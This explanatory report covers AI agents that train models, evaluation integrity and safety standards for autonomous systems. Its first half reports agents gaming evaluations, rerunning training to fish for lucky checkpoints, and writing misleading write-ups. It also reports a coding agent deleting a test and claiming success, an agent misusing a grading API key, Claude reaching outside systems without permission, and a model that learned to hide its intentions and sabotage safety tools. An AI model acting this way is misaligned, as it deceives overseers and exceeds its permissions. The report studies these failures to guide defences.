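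Cheating by a model can make a measurement of its abilities almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The trade magazine R&D World reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, and that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so the post is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

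An evaluator can prevent direct copying by keeping the questions where the agent cannot reach them and returning only a score. PostTrainBench uses public benchmarks and gives its agents internet access, so it relies on rules and the judge. The evidence for hidden tests is mostly indirect. When Chen and colleagues tried their agents' safety methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, the improvements persisted, so a hidden test can at least confirm that a gain is real. Researchers would have to give the same agents the same task, once with public questions and once with hidden ones, to measure how much cheating hidden tests prevent. Hiding an answer also does not help if the model has already learned it in training, as happened in InnovationEval.

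### Picking the luckiest run

An agent allowed to submit many models can raise its score even on a hidden test by submitting until one scores well by chance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did this in InnovationEval by submitting models from nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that repeated runs of one method vary around the same average with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, following a bell curve. The probability that all n runs score less than z standard deviations above the average is Φ(z)^n, where Φ(z) is again the share of the bell curve below z. For ten runs and z = 1, this is 0.841^10, or 18%, so in the other 82% of cases at least one run beats the average by more than 1.5 points. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives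 the expected lead of the best run:

expected lead = σ ∫ n z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

For ten runs the integral is 1.54, and the best run is expected to look 1.5 × 1.54 = 2.3 points better than average.

| Identical runs | Expected lead in standard deviations | Expected lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

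The first few repetitions do most of the damage.

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so one run may produce a better model than another. A developer who needs one good model can train ten and keep the best, provided that fresh test questions confirm the choice. But the agents in InnovationEval had to show that a technique worked, and a model that did better by chance is not evidence of that.

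The remedy is to rerun the chosen method with new seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. A new run is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so the expected lead of 2.3 points disappears. The average of k new runs has a standard error of σ/√k, which is 0.5 points for nine runs. If the old method also gets nine new runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so a real gain of two points would usually be detectable.

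The statistics behind this remedy are sound, and researchers have used it on agents' work. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Fable tried to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Its best solution started with small images, which are quicker to process, and moved on to larger ones. The researchers measured this solution 200 times, which reduces the random variation in the average to about a fourteenth of that in a single run, and it was still faster than the previous record-holder's. Repeating the training that often was practical because each run is very short. Pre-training a large model 200 times would be too expensive, so a team has to confirm a method on small models and accept some risk that it won't work on large ones.

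Fresh seeds also don't help if the agent chose its analysis after seeing the data. R&D World reports that in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer David Africa complained that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". A team can guard against this by making the agent record which measure and comparison it will use before the experiment starts.

### What the reports left out

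Sol's write-up in InnovationEval didn't mention the repeated runs. Fable 5's mentioned them in passing, and only for some of the measures. Owen and Bye found that both write-ups also described the agents' techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on. The statements were not directly untrue, but they would have led a reader to believe that the agents had invented something useful.

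Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, they had to check every result, which they argue undercuts the value of using AI for research. If an agent produces ten reports a week and each takes a person half a day to check, that person spends the whole five-day week checking. Checking then becomes a bottleneck, like code review at Anthropic.

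Misleading reports also occur in everyday programming. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A language model judged every session against a written rubric, counting a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The two groups had different users, tasks and models, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to any one of these. Few of the sessions may have involved training a model.

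AI agents seem to do much worse when they write research papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers (84%). Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The percentage is not comparable with Zhang's, because Zhang counted only severe cases and a research paper makes many more claims that could be wrong than a coding session does.

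Automated checking may lower the cost of finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI checkers found in papers evaluating public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, found 99% on test papers with a single error. The price of finding half of the errors had fallen roughly 90-fold in a year. A checker that finds most errors can still raise many false alarms, which a person then has to deal with.

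A more basic limitation is that a checker that reads only the finished paper cannot find what the paper omits. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns, and Owen and Bye found them in the transcripts. Developers should therefore keep a complete record of every run where the agent cannot edit it, and give that record to the checker along with the report. Automated checkers' results on papers are encouraging, but they may not carry over to comparing a report with thousands of pages of logs.

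### Access that agents should not have used

Some tests in PostTrainBench use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agents received a key that gave them paid access to OpenAI's service. The scoring script included a notice that the key was only for grading. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that generating training data with the service was against the rules and looked for public data instead. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training examples.

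Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could process by then. If so, the agent forgot the rule more than it chose to ignore it, but the same could happen with any rule that exists only as an instruction in a long task. The judge was not checking for this violation either, because its instructions cover only training data and models. A key that worked only inside the scoring script would have prevented the violation whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

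Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude took on outside websites without permission, mostly by working around restrictions. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified each agency and says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent that searches the web for data or methods while training a model has the same opportunities to act without permission, though these cases don't show that agents do so during training.

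Anthropic had already reported more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and the fourth incident was discovered in August.

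Restricting permissions means giving an agent only the files, keys and connections that its task requires, usually inside a sandbox, a closed environment that cuts it off from other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* provides some evidence that this works. The company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find that models had made use of configuration errors, though none of these errors led to the compromise of an outside system. The sandbox therefore seems to hold when people set it up correctly, so engineers need to test the restrictions before they run an agent.

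Anthropic has added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible second barrier, but no one can say how much protection it adds until the company publishes how many attempts it misses.

### Faults passed from model to model

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and faults in that text can pass to later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, a decline researchers call "model collapse". By the ninth generation, a prompt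 about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

A simple statistical model shows how it happens. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with variance σ². Each generation draws n examples from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve to them. A finite sample tends to miss rare values, and the standard estimate of the variance is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations the expected variance is

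σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 examples per generation, 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Rare cases disappear first, and later models cannot relearn them because their training data no longer contain any. In the hospital example, cases of a rare heart condition would be among the first to disappear from the data.

This calculation assumes that every generation throws away the real data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that people normally add generated data to what they already have. They trained language models on short stories under both conditions. Performance deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to them. For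 linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, they also proved a limit. If the first generation has a test error of e, replacing the data raises the error to n × e after n generations. When the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64e

After ten generations the error is therefore ten times as large in one case and at most 1.55 times as large in the other.

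This is a good reply to the claim that training on generated text must ruin later models, but the problem remains because the total amount of data grows with every generation. If each generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, real text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine rounds, and a developer who can train on only part of the total will use less and less real text. Both studies also used small models and unfiltered output, whereas developers usually filter what models write. Most importantly, developers can keep real data only if they can tell which data are real.

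A model can pass its traits to another model through training data, even when the data has been filtered to remove references to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. The share of answers in which this "student" named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. In another version, the "teacher" had acquired harmful tendencies from training on insecure computer code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions.

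The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short derivation suggests why. Suppose that the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each weight affects the output. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

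ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by Δ, to see whether it points in the same direction, gives η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not away from it, even if the training examples have nothing to do with the trait. If the two start from different weights, they no longer share the same J and the argument fails. The derivation covers only a single small step, so the experiments have to show how much of a trait actually transfers.

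The remedy for both problems is data provenance, a record of where each example came from, which model generated it and what that model was trained on. With such a record, a team can keep a fixed share of human text, use a teacher from a different model family, and remove everything written by a model later found to be faulty. The experiments directly support the first two measures. They give no evidence that reading the examples would be enough, since the filtered numbers looked ordinary.

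### From tests to production training

Much less is known about how often these failures affect the models that companies release, but the conditions for some of them exist. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that its staff use Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had observed the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Cloud and colleagues found that traits transfer when the model generating the data and the model learning from it share a base model, which may be the case when a later Claude model learns from an earlier one's data. That is a reason to check for transfer, but not evidence that it has occurred.

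In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat in real coding environments from Claude's development, then trained it in them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model learned to cheat and also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. Flawed scoring in training can therefore damage behaviour well outside the task. But the researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often cheating happens in ordinary training.

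Anthropic carried out the largest search of a company's own records after its fourth security incident. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning. An automated scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, which is fairly strong evidence that break-ins of that kind are rare at Anthropic. But the scan would not have selected transcripts in which a model cheated on its reward without using the internet, so the search provides little evidence about reward hacking.

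Test results may also exaggerate the risk. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description moved its success rate in the opposite direction from a true one. The models may therefore have failed some tests because they misunderstood their purpose. Misunderstanding is a less convincing excuse for an agent that copies 448 exam questions into its training data, and OpenAI's comparison did not cover that kind of behaviour.

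## What standards for autonomous systems require

A company that lets agents train its models still has to convince customers and regulators that the result is fit for use, and they need to know what evidence to ask for. Technical standards show what manufacturers, officials and other experts have agreed on. Product safety standards apply to a product, such as a driverless taxi, management system standards to the organisation that makes it, and interoperability standards to how the product exchanges data and commands with other equipment. A company can meet one kind and ignore the others, so a claim to be "certified to international standards" means little unless it names the standards.

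### Product safety: road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a brake controller that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Engineers give each hazard three ratings: severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) from 1 to 4, and controllability (how hard it is for people to prevent the harm) from 1 to 3. They look up the combination in a table, which gives the same result as adding the ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard at the strictest safety level, D, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

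The braking fault could kill someone (3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (4), and the driver behind can rarely avoid a collision (3), so it belongs at level D. The usual target at that level is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, reaches that total in two and a half years. Nobody in a driverless taxi can brake or steer, so engineers will usually have to give its faults the worst controllability rating.

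ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A car's camera may work perfectly and its software may run as written, but the trained network that interprets the images may still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers can redesign the car to handle a known hazard, or keep the car away from it. For unknown hazards, they can only search, in simulation and on the road, until they can argue that few remain. Most of the faults that automated training introduces would come under ISO 21448. For example, if an agent removed all the images of wheelchair users from the training data, the car might fail to recognise them even though none of its parts was defective.

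Under UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for products that work without human supervision, the manufacturer brings all this evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard requires an independent assessment and contains long lists of topics that the manufacturer must either address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark.

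Governments took up the same approach in 2026. On 24 June the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted identical rules under two treaties for automated driving at SAE Level 3 and above. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver.

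The rules do not define that driver precisely. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose their own method of comparison as long as they explain it, so two companies could meet the same requirement against different benchmarks. Some basic definitions are also unsettled. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some members wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision. The UN working party wants to give the group that drafted the rules three more years to resolve such issues.

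The June vote did not bring the rules into force everywhere. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under the 1958 treaty, which lets a car made in one member country go on sale in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the official notification, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives member governments six months to object. Regulation No. 185 fails only if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, meaning at least 13 of 62. It is therefore still formally a draft in early December 2026 and should take effect at the end of January 2027.

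The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition. Its version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country should begin adopting some or all of a template once the vote has passed, and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot. China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the EU, manufacturers can already seek approval for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

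### A small safety case

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the UN rules. For example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in one district of a city might make the main claim that they will be at least as safe there as a competent and careful driver. It would have to support this claim for each hazard, such as a child running out ten metres in front of the taxi from behind a parked van.

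The taxi's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the taxi needs 13.6 metres to stop from 40 km/h, which is too far. From 30 km/h it needs 8.3 metres. The company therefore limits the taxi to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles and divides the argument into smaller claims:

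| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi never exceeds 30 km/h beside parked vehicles | Software tests and speed records from road trials | The software does not recognise a parked vehicle |
| It detects the child and brakes within 0.3 seconds | 300 track trials with moving dummies, with no late braking | Real children look and move differently |
| It decelerates at 6 m/s² or more | Brake measurements on dry and wet asphalt | Ice, fallen leaves or worn tyres |
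| No single electronic fault disables the brakes | Fault analysis under ISO 26262 | One cause, such as water, damages two parts at once |

An assessor looks for conditions in which the argument fails. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², the taxi needs 11.2 metres to stop and hits the child. The company can keep its taxis off the road in those conditions or lower the limit to 25 km/h, which brings the distance down to 8.1 metres. It must also record how quickly the taxis stop in service, because repeated slow stops would show that one of its assumptions was wrong.

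Some risk remains whatever the company does. If the child appears only five metres ahead, the taxi cannot stop in time from 30 km/h, but it slows to about 23 km/h before impact. A human driver who takes a full second to react would hit the child at 30 km/h. The company can therefore argue that the taxi does no worse than a careful driver here, although a very careful driver might have passed the van more slowly.

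A weakness of safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent assessor can help only if they have enough time and expertise to find a hazard the manufacturer left out.

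### The limits of test driving

The 300 successful track trials give 95% confidence that the taxi brakes late in fewer than 1% of such cases. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 trials in a row without a late response would happen at most 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths on the road. If F is the failure rate per mile and a fleet drives n miles without a failure, the confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F is

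C = 1 − (1 − F)^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With C at 95%, n comes to about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Stronger claims take much longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
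|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even the smallest figure for deaths, 275 million miles, is optimistic because it assumes that none occur. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times safer would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

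*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like those in *Driving to Safety* use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is right for large improvements. For a car with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula for showing an improvement gives only about 31 million miles, which cannot be right because even a car with a perfect record would need 275 million. But the 275 million figure does not use the approximation, and the 11 billion figure involves about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

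Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, which assumes no deaths. The evidence on more common events is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes instead of 58, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped.

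Waymo gathered these miles in commercial service, but a regulator has to decide before a car goes on sale. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving cannot settle that decision. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes, along with rules that governments can revise as they learn more. The UN relies on safety cases and monitoring for much the same reason. More miles also cannot solve the problem of software changes, because miles driven with the old version are evidence that the new one is safe only if the change did not make it worse.

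### Management systems: certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Management has to adopt a policy, make people responsible for carrying it out, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside body can audit and certify the organisation.

Suppose the company with the hospital triage model, whose agent discarded the records of patients with a rare heart condition, applies for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its data quality procedure tells staff and agents to remove faulty records and log the reason. The auditor finds that the agent logged "implausible values" for every deleted record, a manager reviewed the totals each month, and everyone had the required training. The company receives the certificate because it followed its procedure, but the model still sends patients with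 the condition home. The auditor never tested the model, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company works.

Auditors also see only a sample of that work. If 2% of a company's projects contain a serious data error and the auditor examines ten, the chance that none of the ten contains an error is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A certificate is still useful because a company that logs its deletions can trace the mistake after the first complaint, whereas a company without records may never find it.

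Europe's standards bodies are drafting a separate quality management standard for the AI Act. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's researchers, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the Act in its objectives and approach. International standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a rare condition that affects one patient in 10,000 may be a small commercial risk to the triage company even though it could kill that patient.

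The draft standard, prEN 18286, is titled "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes" in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It is for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines as those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The JRC researchers wanted it to cover each product from planning and design to monitoring after sale. Under such a standard, the triage company would have to connect its data procedure to the risks of this model, and an auditor could ask how it had checked that the deletions did not remove a group of patients.

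Complying with prEN 18286 will not show that the model is safe, because even once the standard is harmonised, the presumption of conformity will cover only the Act's duty to have a quality management system. The Act has separate requirements for the product itself, including accuracy, data quality and human oversight. JRC also doubts that standards can set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, and recommends that they tell providers how to choose a threshold and what evidence to keep. If the committees follow this advice, providers will often have to set their own thresholds, such as the acceptable number of missed heart attacks.

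### Interoperability: connecting agents to tools and machines

Interoperability standards let different products work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to software. A small program called a server connects to a tool, such as a database or calendar, and lists what an agent can do with it. The agent sends a request in the standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting 10 agents to 50 tools could take 500 separate pieces of software without a common format, one for each pair, but MCP reduces this to 60, one for each agent and each tool.

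The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse each request, but the protocol cannot enforce this. A server can label a tool as harmless, for instance because it only reads data, but the label is no more reliable than whoever wrote it.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) extends this idea to physical equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. The company released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A standards committee produced ISO 26262, but Anthropic developed MHS, at first with the HHMI Janelia research campus, and has since tested it with selected laboratories and manufacturers.

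Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to use a device that heats samples. A scientist describes the device in ordinary language, or lets an agent interview them about it. The driver, the software that connects the device to the computer, then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent that has never used the device can find it on the network, read the file, check the temperature and set a new one. If the file sets a limit of 100 °C, the driver should reject a command to heat to 150 °C. A manufacturer can also limit the speed and angles of a robot arm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

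Anthropic and its partners report promising results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster with MHS. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returned lasers to the right frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But Genentech's researchers had to explain to Claude that errors in a protein test came from foam in the samples, not from a software bug.

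A limit of this kind prevents only the errors that its author foresaw. The limits may allow heating to 90 °C and adding a solvent, but heating the solvent could start a fire. If an agent helped to write the reference file and recorded the wrong limit, the driver would enforce it. Agents can also combine commands into a script that runs without further reasoning, so a fast operation may run without a person or model judging each step. MHS does not specify who has to watch the machine, how competent the agent has to be, or who pays for damage. Anthropic says it is still developing safety evaluations and will publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source. The law may fill some of the gaps. For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions based on AI from 20 January 2027.

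Message formats and temperature limits do not show on whose behalf an agent is acting. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. Identity means a system can determine which agent is making a request and who is responsible for it. Authorisation means the agent receives only the permissions it needs, preferably for a limited time, and its owner can withdraw them.

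Authorisation this narrow would have stopped the PostTrainBench agent that misused its grading key, but it does not ensure that a permitted action is wise. The triage company's agent was authorised to delete records, and a perfect log of its identity would only have made it easier to identify the agent afterwards.

### Systems retrained after approval

In traditional product approval, assessors assume that the product on sale will be the same as the one they examined. With an automated training pipeline, a company can produce a new version every week. Fully assessing each version would be slow and expensive, and might keep the company from correcting a known fault. Without any reassessment, the approval would soon apply to a model no longer in use.

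In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release a change that follows it. Any other significant change still needs one.

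A plan for the triage model might allow retraining every three months on new patients' records, with the same inputs and medical purpose. Each new version would have to recognise at least 95% of emergencies in a hidden test set and do no worse than the previous version for any listed group of patients. Otherwise, hospitals would keep the previous version. The company could leave all the retraining to an agent, because people would already have decided what it may change and what counts as success.

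Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. If the test set contains 30 patients with the rare heart condition and the model recognises all of them, the formula Kalra and Paddock used gives 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 9.5% of such patients. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If an agent submits 20 inadequate versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require confirmation on new patients.

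In the EU AI Act, the equivalent rule depends on the term "substantial modification". A change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. If a system goes on learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation do not count. Applied to the triage model, the rule would work roughly like this:

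| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining that follows the documented plan and passes its tests | No |
| An unplanned change to the colours on the screen | No, unless it makes the output harder to understand |
| An unplanned change of training data that makes the model less accurate for older patients | Yes, if the model no longer meets the accuracy or data requirements |
| Using the model to decide who can go home early instead of whom a doctor should see first | Yes, because the purpose is different |

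Under this rule, a hospital that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the legal duties of a provider for the modified system, and the original company is no longer its provider. A hospital that has an agent fine-tune the model on local patients' data could therefore acquire duties that it lacks the staff and documents to fulfil.

It is hard to tell whether an unplanned change has harmed compliance. The provider may have to repeat most of its tests to find out, and the size of the change is a poor guide. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, for instance, training on insecure computer code gave the "teacher" model harmful tendencies unrelated to programming. The Commission nevertheless uses size as a guide for general-purpose models. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than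 a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would fall far below that threshold, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

A well-constructed safety case can reduce the work a company has to repeat after retraining. If the taxi company retrains only the network that detects pedestrians, it has to repeat the 300 track trials and check that the taxi still recognises parked vehicles, but the brake measurements remain valid. This depends on keeping the parts separate. If one network turned camera images directly into steering and braking, any retraining could affect both the car's speed beside parked vans and its response to a child, so the company would need new evidence for both.

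## How standards are written, and the automation of drafting and checking

Most of the standards the triage company would need under the EU AI Act don't exist yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Software could speed up some of the drafting and much of the checking, but a large part of the delay comes from people having to agree.

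### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping through logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. In April, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026.

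In October 2025 the technical boards that oversee the two bodies' work asked the joint AI committee to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the usual second vote if national members approved it at the public enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure", intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

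Several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Their concerns were reasonable, because experts who receive a nearly finished text have less influence than experts who write it, and a company may build its product to the first version of a standard before anyone corrects a mistake found at the enquiry. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that took account of the concerns, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

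Part of the shortcut will become normal practice from early 2027. Under the reforms in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, European standards on any subject will by default go straight from a successful enquiry to publication. The permanent version has more safeguards than the emergency one, because the committee must consider all the comments before publication, and any technical change it makes leads to a second vote.

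Meanwhile the legal duties were due to start without the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it arrives whether or not the standards do. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards among its reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* compares the dates:

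| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Only one of the requested standards has completed the process. The quality management standard, drafted as prEN 18286, is now EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, so it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development in late October.

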